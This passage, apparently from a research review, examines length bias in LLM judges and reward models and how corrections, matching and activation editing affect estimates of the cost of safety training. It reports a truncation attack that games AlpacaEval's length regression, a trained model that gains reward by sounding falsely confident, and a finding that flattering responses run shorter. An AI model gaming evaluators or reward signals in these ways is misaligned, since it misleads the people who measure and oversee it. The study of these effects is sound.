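Something similar can happen without a deliberate mismatch. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, describe a 12,000-token answer to a chemistry question (a token is a word or part of one) that covered a lot of background but spent only a few sentences on the actual problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while human experts gave it 5.87. The team chose this case to illustrate a failure and did not vary length, so it doesn't show how often judges overrate answers like this. In the same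 paper, the accuracy of four recent judges fell with length on some kinds of document, rose on others and showed no clear pattern on the rest.

### Padding an answer without adding content

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, came closer to changing length alone. They had a language model reword 4,606 answers to prompts about safety topics, such as misinformation and self-harm, to make each answer longer without changing its meaning. Eleven judges then compared each answer with its longer version and either picked the safer one or called a tie. A tie was the correct verdict because both versions meant the same thing.

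In a separate test, the researchers added a stock apology, saying that the chatbot could not respond, before the full, unchanged answer. The table gives each judge's net preference, which is the share of pairs in which it chose the altered version minus the share in which it chose the original. Zero means that the judge called ties or chose each version equally often.

| Judge | Net preference for longer wording | Net preference for an added apology |
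|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +8 | +66 |
| Llama 3 8B | +1 | +48 |
| Command R Plus | 0 | −2 |
| Command R | +8 | −49 |
| Mistral Large | −5 | +39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −22 | +40 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −5 | +46 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −12 | +67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −25 | +97 |
| GPT-4o | −14 | +83 |
| GPT-4o mini | −9 | +76 |

Seven of the eleven judges favoured the shorter wording, and none favoured the longer one by more than 8 points. The apology also made answers longer, but it had a far larger effect, usually in the opposite direction. A closing offer of further help made less than 10 points of difference for most judges, and a fake source mostly counted against an answer. The content of the added text therefore mattered more than its length.

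A judge normally compares two different models, so Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also altered every answer from one model in a pair and measured the change in its win rate. Longer wording changed the win rate by less than 2.5 points for every judge, while the apology changed it by as much as 15 points.

GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preference for shorter wording of any judge here, even though the same version strongly rewarded detail in Hu and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that the content stayed fixed this time. Another is that the judges had to choose the safer answer, and more words on a dangerous topic may look riskier.

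The rewording may not have been completely neutral either. In the paper's example, it changed the description of the evidence from "clear" to "irrefutable" in an answer promoting the chemtrails conspiracy theory. A judge could reasonably rate the second version worse, so the scores below zero may reflect the stronger language as well as a bias against longer answers.

Another experiment padded refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* paired each prompt in AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with a terse refusal and with a longer one that added only empty words. The judge scored harm from 1 (safest) to 5 and gave both kinds of refusal a 1. The paper also looked at 998 refusals written by its models, which ranged from 6 to 95 words. Longer ones tended to get slightly higher harm scores, with a correlation of 0.21. Refusals from two of the training methods averaged 17 and 71 words, but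 both sets had a mean harm score of 1.09.

These results show no sign that padding makes a refusal look safer. But the test could hardly have detected this, since a terse refusal already gets the best possible score. The 71-word refusals also differ from the 17-word ones in more than length, because they explain what is wrong with the request.

Neither padding experiment had judges compare answers for helpfulness, which is the comparison used to measure a drop in helpfulness. A judge could ignore padding when deciding whether an answer is dangerous but still favor padded answers when deciding which is more helpful.

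### How strongly current judges favour length

Newer judges differ widely. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models judge 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. They estimated the effect of length with a regression, without altering the answers, and held several other features constant, including the number of citations and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other.

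Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B strongly preferred longer answers. Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one of the four with special training in comparing answers, had almost no preference for length. The researchers who had judged the same pairs showed no clear preference either. An increase of one standard deviation in length made them 1.2 percentage points less likely to choose an answer, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Compared with these careful raters, Gemma and Qwen had a length bias on this task, and Skywork had little or none.

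All four judges also gave more credit for unique content than the researchers did, which fits the idea that judges overvalue apparent information. But the automatic measure of unique content is imperfect, so the length estimates for Gemma and Qwen may still include some reaction to content.

These results seem to conflict with those of Maia Polo and colleagues, whose six judges all gave longer answers less credit than people did. The difference could come from the judges, the questions or the way each team measured content. It could also come from the people, since researchers judging answers in their own field may have less patience for length than visitors to a chatbot website. Whatever the cause, an estimate for one judge on one kind of question is a poor guide to another judge on other kinds of question.

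LLMBar is a harder test of whether judges can recognise which answer follows an instruction. In its adversarial part, the worse answer looks better on the surface and is usually longer, so always picking the shorter answer is right about 80% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran 50 open-weight judges on this part, showing each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. The judges agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. On the easy part, the median judge was right 89% of the time.

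However, 28% of the judges scored at or above chance. Length doesn't explain the whole failure, because the judges agreed with the human labels only 48.2% of the time even on a subset where length didn't indicate the right answer. Either other signs of polish also misled them, or they couldn't tell which answer followed the instruction. The benchmark's examples were chosen to mislead judges, so its failure rate is a poor guide to how often length misleads a judge on everyday prompts.

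### Telling a judge to ignore length

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the judge's prompt. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence warning against length bias, all four judges made the same choice as before in at least 97% of cases. Skywork had almost no length preference to correct, so little change was the desired result. For Gemma and Qwen, it suggests that the instruction left most of the preference in place. Asking the judges to reason step by step changed more decisions, up to 16% for some judges, but these changes didn't necessarily reduce the bias.

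Mukherjee and Sitaram got a somewhat better result with a prompt that told judges to ignore both length and position. Average accuracy across six judges and four benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 61.7%. Some of that gain may be unrelated to length, because averaging the verdicts from both answer orders, which corrects only for position, raised accuracy to 60.0% without any new instruction.

Both experiments left the answers unchanged, so content can't explain the changes. The results suggest that researchers shouldn't assume a judge is free of length bias just because its prompt forbids it. A better check is to give the judge pairs of answers that differ only in padding and count how often it picks the longer one.

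### Removing length from inside a judge

Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the judges' internal workings. As a language model reads two answers, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works from. The team trained a simple classifier to read length from these numbers. The classifier's weights define a direction: the further the activations lie along it, the greater the length that the classifier reads from them. The researchers then removed that component while the judge was running. For activations h and a single direction û of length one, the operation is:

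h′ = h − (h · û)û

The dot product h · û measures how far the activations lie along the length direction. The subtraction sets that amount to zero and leaves the components at right angles to the direction unchanged.

Editing the judges' activations along a direction associated with length cut the measured length bias from 0.41, a strong preference for longer answers, to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter ones. Zero means no bias. Because the researchers edited the judges and not the answers, this is direct evidence that activations along this direction help cause the preference for length. Directions from one judge also shifted the scores of a different judge, which suggests that the models represent length in related ways.

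The edit could also make the judge less sensitive to real differences in content. If longer answers usually contain more information, a classifier that detects length can also pick up signs of information, and removing the direction may then remove both.

Yet the judges agreed with human labels just as often after the edit as before, so any verdicts the edit corrected must have been offset by others it made wrong. Along with the poor results on the length-balanced part of LLMBar, this suggests that length bias was only one of several reasons for the judges' mistakes.

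The judges' activations often carried signs of which answer people would prefer, even when the verdict went the other way. A second classifier, trained to predict the human label from those activations, was right 84.6% of the time on the adversarial part of LLMBar. After the team removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, it was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels.

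In a study of safety training, a judge with no length bias can therefore still get the size of a loss wrong. It would no longer score the tuned version lower for writing less, but a confident tone or false detail could still skew its scores.

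## Correcting scores for length by regression and matching

Few researchers can edit a judge's activations, and many use closed models whose inner workings they can't see, so they usually correct the judge's scores instead. One method is to fit a regression to the verdicts and use it to predict the win rate for answers of equal length. The other is length matching, which compares only answers of similar length.

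### The AlpacaEval regression

Dubois and colleagues designed their correction for AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo's answers are the fixed baseline. For each pair of answers, the judge gives a probability that it prefers the model's answer, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. The team fitted this logistic regression to them:

P(judge prefers the model on instruction x) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d ÷ s) + ψ · γₓ)

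The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t), turns any number t into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Inside the brackets are three terms:

- θ is the model term. It is the same for every instruction and represents how good the model's answers are relative to the baseline's, apart from length.
- φ · tanh(d ÷ s) is the length term. The difference d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the length coefficient. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and three give 0.995.
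- ψ · γₓ is the instruction term. The baseline may be much better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. γₓ represents the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly the model's results follow that pattern. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise.

To find the length-controlled win rate, the team sets the length term to zero, as if the two answers were equally long, and averages the predictions:

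length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic(θ + ψ · γₓ)

Suppose θ is −0.2, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × (−0.76) = −0.61, so the log-odds are −0.81 and the model has a 30.8% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2 and the chance is 45.0%.

If the baseline were the untuned version of the same model, the length-controlled win rate minus 50 percentage points would estimate the natural direct effect of safety training. The estimate would be sound only if the regression included everything that affects both length and the judge's verdict.

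The way the team fits the regression makes this condition harder to meet. It estimates the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then estimates θ, φ and ψ separately for each model. This keeps published scores from changing whenever a new model joins. But each model's length coefficient then depends only on how its own results differ between instructions where its answer is relatively long and those where it is relatively short. If a model writes shorter answers to the instructions it handles badly, the coefficient will partly reflect that poor performance.

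### What the correction does to the scores

When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to be concise, its raw win rate against its own default answers was 22.9%. The correction raises this to 41.9%. It therefore attributes 19 of the 27 points lost to length and leaves a loss of about 8. These are the length-controlled win rates for all six models that Dubois and colleagues tested with different prompts:

| Model | Concise | No extra instruction | Detailed |
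|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% |

After the correction, the prompt makes almost no difference to Mixtral's score. Claude 2.1 still scores 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one, down from 15, and the older GPT-4 also scores 12 points higher, down from 14. The correction raised all three scores for each of these two models. The remaining gap could reflect real differences in content, or a length effect that the regression missed.

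The correction also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters compared with 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo, rose 20 places. A fine-tuned Mistral model from the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell 8 places. Many of the models that fell furthest were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers.

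Dubois and colleagues then compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on public votes. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is modest because the raw scores already agreed well with the votes, and its p-value of 0.07 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

### Models that are short because they fail

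Anyone who knows how the regression works can exploit it with a truncation attack. The attacker keeps only the answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cuts all the others down to a few characters. The model then wins when the lengths are similar and loses when its answer is short, so the regression attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this attack, it raised GPT-4's score from 3.7% to 25.9%.

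The safeguard is regularisation, a penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. The attack then yielded 12.2%. The penalty is so weak that it barely affects the scores of ordinary models.

A safety fine-tune can produce similar data without cheating, because a model that refuses some prompts in one sentence also loses when its answers are short. Regularisation limits the resulting error but doesn't remove it, so researchers still need to separate refusals from other answers before applying the correction.

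The team also tested two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and the win rate on instructions where it is shorter. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Score | Points gained by truncation | Variation across the three prompts | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
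|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalised | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Length balancing fails badly under attack because a handful of answers can count for half the score. If a model wrote a longer answer on only 5 of the 805 instructions, won those 5 and lost the other 800, its length-balanced win rate would be 50%. If a safety-trained model nearly always writes less than its untuned version, half its score would also depend on the few prompts where it wrote more.

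Length normalisation resists truncation better than the regression does, but its result is no longer a true win rate. With the regression, a model compared with itself always scores 50%, and the scores of two opponents always add up to 100%.

### A regression on human votes

LMSYS applied a similar correction to the votes on Chatbot Arena. The site's ratings come from a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each model a strength, β, and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds features of the two answers:

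P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + γ₃Z₃ + γ₄Z₄)

The Z values are differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases, and each γ is the weight that voters give to one of them. For length, LMSYS first calculates (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B), then normalises the result. Before normalisation, a 20-token difference gives −0.33 if A has 20 tokens and B has 40, but only −0.02 if A has 500 and B has 520.

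Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. After the correction, the small models Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini dropped from joint 6th place to 18th and 11th respectively, and Claude 3 Opus climbed from 16th to 10th.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times its value with length included. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the higher coefficient partly reflected the effect of length. LMSYS warns that the length coefficient could likewise reflect unmeasured quality, and it planned randomised trials of length and formatting to address this.

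Unlike the AlpacaEval regression, style control uses one length coefficient for all models, so a single model that often refuses or breaks off early should have little influence on that coefficient. The adjustment would still raise that model's score for its short answers, but at the same rate as for every other model.

The votes also come from people, so a correction doesn't necessarily make the ranking more accurate. LMSYS treats style as a real part of what people prefer and published the corrected ranking alongside the original.

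### Matching answers by length

Hu and colleagues match answers by length instead of using regression. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has GPT-4 Turbo answers in five length ranges, and the judge compares a model's answer with the one from the same range. A 150-word answer is compared with the GPT-4 Turbo answer from the 0–200 word range, and a 500-word answer with the one from the 400–600 word range. Because the two answers are already similar in length, there is no need to estimate a length coefficient.

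The team used this to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They compared three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO. DPO made answers about 80 words longer on average.

| Model | Gain in win rate from DPO, original benchmark | Gain with matched opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Tülu 2 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
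| Tülu 2 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Matching removed between 16% and 32% of the gain in win rate, measured in percentage points. All of these win rates are below 20%, where a one-point difference corresponds to a larger difference in log-odds than it does near 50%. On the log-odds scale, matching removed between 33% and 47% of the gain. On either scale, more than half of the apparent improvement remained after matching, and the rest was associated with the extra length.

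Length matching can also mean keeping the original opponent and discarding pairs whose answers differ greatly in length. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six general-purpose models on medical questions and had three judges compare each one with its base model on 516 clinical cases. For two of the judges, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, they repeated the calculation using only pairs in which one answer had between 0.8 and 1.25 times as many words as the other.

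| Base model | Typical length, fine-tune ÷ base | Gemma: all pairs | Gemma: similar length | Qwen: all pairs | Qwen: similar length | Similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 1.20 | 89.1% | 85.8% | 84.5% | 82.4% | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.27 | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 65.4% | 217 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.55 | 82.3% | 74.0% | 72.1% | 63.0% | 50 |
| Apertus 8B | 2.44 | 75.3% | 59.5% | 61.7% | 47.6% | 42 |
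| EuroLLM 22B | 2.37 | 59.0% | 45.5% | 49.8% | 52.3% | 44 |

The fine-tuned version of Apertus 8B seemed much better than its base model, with a win rate of 75.3% when Gemma was the judge. On answers of similar length, that win rate fell to 59.5%, and Qwen slightly preferred the base model. The two fine-tunes whose answers were only a little longer than their base models' lost no more than 5 points with either judge.

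The 59.5% figure is very uncertain, since it comes from 42 of the 516 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of 46.4% to 73.8%. For EuroLLM 22B, matching lowered the win rate with one judge and raised it with the other. The sixth model, EuroLLM 9B, had only six pairs of similar length, too few to support a conclusion. Matching therefore leaves the least data where lengths differ most, which is where a correction would matter most.

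The matched cases may also be unusual. A fine-tune that normally writes more than twice as much as its base model may match it only on simple questions, or on questions where the base model happened to write a lot. The win rate on matched cases could then differ from the overall win rate because the questions differ, even if the judge ignores length.

These fine-tunes made answers longer, so a judge with a length bias would overstate their benefit. The same bias would overstate the harm of a safety fine-tune that shortens answers. Finding enough matched pairs is equally difficult in both cases.

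Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also adjusted HealthBench scores for length, using a fixed rule from OpenAI's evaluation code. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations that a judge grades against criteria written by doctors. The rule deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate below that. This adjustment cut the fine-tuned Apertus 70B's gain from 10.0 points to 4.6 and turned EuroLLM 22B's gain of 3.5 points into a loss of 3.3.

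But the largest gains on HealthBench had been in completeness, so much of the extra text probably met the doctors' criteria. A fixed penalty for length deducts as much when the model adds a symptom it had previously left out as when it adds a paragraph of padding.

### Corrected scores compared with human verdicts

The best test of a length correction is whether it brings the judge's verdicts closer to people's. Hu and colleagues asked people to compare GPT-4 Turbo's default answers with answers it gave under three other prompts. One prompt asked for brevity, one asked for detail, and a third, called "Quality Enhancement", asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The table shows how often the answers from each prompt beat the default ones.

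| Answers | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw scores were within about 5 points of the human scores in all three rows, and the correction moved each of them further away. It gave the concise answers a win rate more than three times the one people gave them. It also reversed the order of the other two, placing the answers people liked most slightly below the default.

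The gap between concise and detailed answers was 50.8 points for human raters, 49.9 for the judge, and 19.0 for the judge after the regression correction. Compared with human raters, the judge had almost no length bias on these answers, but the correction still removed more than half of its gap.

AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncorrected because, in the data they had analysed, people showed biases similar to the model judge's. They decided to correct for it when developers began to rise on the leaderboard in ways that the designers thought would probably not have worked on human raters.

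This is consistent with the better agreement with Chatbot Arena, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. Suppose people give three models win rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and a corrected judge gives them 35%, 38% and 41%. The rank correlation is perfect, but the gap between the best and worst models has shrunk from 20 points to 6. An alignment tax is a gap of this kind, so a correction can rank models well and still badly understate the tax.

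Answer lengths in the two tests also varied for different reasons. The Arena comparison covered 38 models, each writing in its usual style. If some had learned to pad their answers because a judge or reward model scored longer answers higher, correcting for length would move them closer to their correct rank. Hu and colleagues asked a single model to leave things out, so its short answers contained less information.

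A safety fine-tune may shorten responses by cutting padding, in which case correcting for length should help. But if it cuts warnings, examples or steps, the correction will hide a loss that people would notice.

AdapAlpaca's results were closer to those of human raters. When the reference answers matched the evaluated answers in length, the judge and the human raters agreed to within 1.2 points for all three kinds of answer. Hu and colleagues conclude that removing the length difference before judging is better than adjusting for it afterwards.

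However, matching by length also changes what the human ratings measure. Raters preferred the concise answers in 10.8% of comparisons with the default answers, but in 29.6% of comparisons with opponents in the same length range. The judge's score of 28.4% is close to the second figure, but the first figure measures the change for a user who used to get the default answers and now gets concise ones.

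Matching by range is also rough, because an answer of 60 words and one of 180 fall in the same range. These differences in length may be one reason the concise answers lost most of their matched comparisons.

### Correcting only what people would not support

If people also reward length, a fairer correction removes only the judge's excess. This requires human scores for at least some of the answers. For each of those, a researcher subtracts the human score H from the judge's score J and fits a line to the difference:

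J − H = a + b × length + error

The slope b is how much more credit the judge gives for each unit of length than people do. Subtracting b × length from the judge's scores removes that excess and keeps the credit for length that people also give. If the judge gives less credit for length than people do, b is negative, and the same subtraction raises the scores of long answers.

Kishore used this regression to detect the length bias built into his simulated scores. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the judges' scores, and explained 20% of the variation in the gap between them. Removing every link between length and the judges' scores would also have removed the part that the human raters shared. Kishore suggests calibrating the judge on a sample of answers with human scores, then repeating all the checks on the calibrated scores.

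The constant a matters much less. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small open-weight judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100. On average, Llama 3 8B scored them 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen2.5 7B 9.5 points higher. If a judge scores the tuned and untuned versions too high by the same amount, the excess cancels when a researcher subtracts one score from the other. It doesn't cancel if the excess grows with length.

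A straight line may be too simple, because a judge could overrate long answers only when it is unsure, or only on some topics. Multicalibration allows for this by adjusting the judge's stated probabilities until they match how often people agree with it, within many groups at once. Suppose a judge is 70% confident in each answer in a set, and people prefer 60% of those that are longer than the alternative but 80% of those that are shorter. The adjusted confidence would be 60% for the longer answers and 80% for the shorter ones.

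*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tests a method of this type, CallM, on five sets of answer pairs with human preferences. CallM uses a numerical summary of the two answers to find groups with systematic errors, so nobody has to name the groups in advance. It cut the error linked to length by a median of about 60%, compared with about 22% for the best of five alternatives, one of which was the AlpacaEval regression.

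One of the datasets has 73,900 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts, with labels for the more helpful answer. On this dataset, the method reduced the error linked to length to 5.6%, compared with 19.2% for the next-best method, and raised the judge's agreement with people from about 63% to 69%. Telling the method explicitly which answer was longer cut the remaining error by about half.

CallM had an advantage over the five alternatives because it learned from human labels and they did not. Other methods that use labels but apply the same adjustment to every pair also did worse than CallM, which suggests that treating groups separately helps. According to the paper, the method doesn't show whether length causes the judge's errors, and it inherits any faults in the human labels. It may also work less well on a new safety fine-tune whose answers differ from those in the labelled data.

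### Side effects of a correction

Without human scores, a researcher has to make assumptions about how length relates to quality. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus for a given length from the average score of answers about that long, then subtract it. This works only if longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones, because otherwise the method also subtracts some of the true quality.

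The method raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.1 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.2. The assumption was therefore accurate enough to help most of these models on that test.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, with all prompts pooled, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of them this new preference was stronger than the original one. With one of the corrected models, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers to school mathematics problems gave 3.6 points lower accuracy.

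Comparing tuned and untuned versions of a model always means comparing two answers to the same prompt. A researcher checking a length correction should therefore measure the remaining length effect within prompts, because the overall correlation between length and score can be near zero even when scores are overcorrected within prompts.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another if a model then trains on the corrected score. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning against a reward model, with and without a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they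 were before training, so the penalty caused these changes.

The team's explanation is that reward models also favour confident answers. Once extra words were penalised, the model dropped its hedges and gained reward by sounding sure. Having less room to work out an answer may also have contributed to the lower accuracy.

If a developer uses length-corrected scores to train a safety fine-tune or to choose between several candidates, a brief, overconfident candidate might beat a more careful one. This can't happen in a study that only measures an alignment tax, because correcting a finished model's score doesn't change the model.

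The same team found that flattering responses tended to be shorter. They analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A correction that raises the scores of short answers would therefore favour those responses too. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking confidence and flattery, as well as length, when correcting a reward model for a bias.

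## How people and judges rate refusals

Safety training can make answers shorter and more cautious, and a model judge may mark them down for either. If people mark down the same answers just as heavily, the penalty is not an artefact of the judge, and a correction should leave it in place. Chatbot Arena votes can help check this because they show what people chose when a model refused.

### What Arena users choose

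*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 Arena comparisons, each with one prompt, two answers and one vote. It sorted the answers into five types. In an ethical refusal, the model declines a request as unsafe, illegal or improper. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks some ability or information, such as today's gold price. In an ethical or technical disclaimer, the model raises the same concerns but still attempts the task. All other answers are standard.

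To sort nearly 100,000 answers, Pasch first searched for phrases like "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", then labelled 3,500 answers by hand from the comparisons that contained them. Pasch then trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on these labels and used it to classify the whole dataset. It correctly classified 88% of the labelled answers that were not used in training. Ethical refusals are rare in the full data, so misclassifying even a few standard answers as ethical refusals could make these refusals look more popular than they are.

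| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Counting only outright wins, users picked ethical refusals less than a quarter as often as standard answers. If each tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score 28.5% and standard answers 51.5%. The 28.5% overstates how well ethical refusals do against answers, because some of the responses they were compared with were also refusals. Against standard answers, ethical refusals won 4% of comparisons outright. This pairing is the closest match to a tuned model refusing a prompt that the untuned version answers.

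Refusals tend to be short, so Pasch used a linear regression to separate the effect of refusing from the effect of length. The regression controlled for the lengths of both answers, the models that wrote them, the type of the opposing answer, and how closely each answer's wording matched the prompt. An ethical refusal still cut the chance of an outright win by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal cut it by 21. Each additional standard deviation of length raised the chance by 8 points.

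The regression gives every extra character the same value, but users may care more about the difference between 20 words and 150 than between 420 and 550. If so, some of the 37 points would come from users reacting to very short answers. But brevity can't easily explain why ethical refusals did so much worse than technical ones, which are often short too.

Models also lose votes when they answer cautiously. In the same regression, an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by 7 points. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found that Arena users in 2024 and 2025 strongly disliked tentative answers, with hedges such as "This might help", even after the analysis accounted for formatting and the model's general ability.

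### Wording and context

Ethical refusals were more likely to win when they were longer or more similar to the prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in length raised the chance of winning by 9 points, and the same increase in similarity raised it by 1.6. Longer refusals often explain the decision or suggest an alternative, so users may have rewarded that content rather than the length. The 9-point estimate is also imprecise, probably because refusals differ little in length. For technical refusals, length had no clear effect.

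Ethical refusals also did better on prompts that a moderation tool had flagged. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's tool, which flags requests involving violence, hate or illegal activity, among other things. It flagged only 30% of them, and the rest included requests for light-hearted jokes and help with cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons and lost 43% on flagged prompts, compared with 7% won and 55% lost on unflagged ones.

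Users may have thought refusals more reasonable when the request was clearly harmful, or the opposing model may have been more likely to refuse those requests too, which would turn losses into ties. These raw percentages can't distinguish between the two explanations. Most refusals in the data were to prompts that the tool classified as acceptable, and users disliked those refusals most.

Arena users write their own prompts, so those who run into refusals may differ from those who don't. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with an experiment on 480 people. Each participant read eight ordinary questions, such as how vaccines work, along with an assigned motive for each. The motive was either harmless, like a medical student's homework, or malicious, like writing a speech against vaccination. The participant then rated a prewritten reply to each question,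 either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal.

Full answers got the best ratings and flat refusals the worst, whatever the motive. The best-rated refusal gave general information without specific details and didn't say it was withholding anything. It lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The researchers assigned the replies, so differences between people who do and don't encounter refusals can't explain the result. But participants were playing a role. Flat refusals are also much shorter than full answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of refusing.

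Newer models still tend to refuse in the way Arena users disliked most. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Most of the models justified their refusals mainly by saying the request was harmful or wrong, rather than by citing their own rules or lack of ability.

### Two judges on the same answers

In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch gave nearly the same comparisons to two model judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Ethical refusals won 31% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 27% of those judged by Llama, compared with 8% of those judged by users. Technical refusals won 27% with GPT-4o, 24% with Llama and 16% with users.

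The gap between the judges' and users' ratings of ethical refusals looks larger than it is because the judges called far fewer ties than users did. For standard answers, 31% of user votes were ties, compared with 9% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 3% of Llama's. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score 28.5% with users, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with Llama. Both judges still rate refusals more leniently than users do, but by 12 and 6 points instead of 23 and 19.

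Pasch again controlled for length, but did not control for which model wrote each answer. An ethical refusal cut the chance of an outright win by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal cut it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

Ties affect these estimates too, but the published figures for wins and losses can be converted to a score that counts each tie as half a win. That score equals ½ × (1 + wins − losses), with wins and losses as shares of all comparisons, so the effect on it is half the difference between the effect on wins and the effect on losses. For ethical refusals among users, this gives ½ × (−32.2 − 26.9), or about −30 points.

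| Feature of the answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −30 | −9 | −20 |
| Technical refusal | −18 | −19 | −27 |
| Ethical disclaimer | −8 | −7 | −12 |
| Technical disclaimer | −9 | −6 | −12 |
| One standard deviation more length | +10 | +5 | +13 |

GPT-4o's leniency applies to ethical refusals, which give a moral or safety reason. It penalised technical refusals about as heavily as the users did, so it is not simply tolerant of short or unhelpful answers. Llama was harsher than users on technical refusals and both kinds of disclaimer, but 10 points more lenient on ethical refusals.

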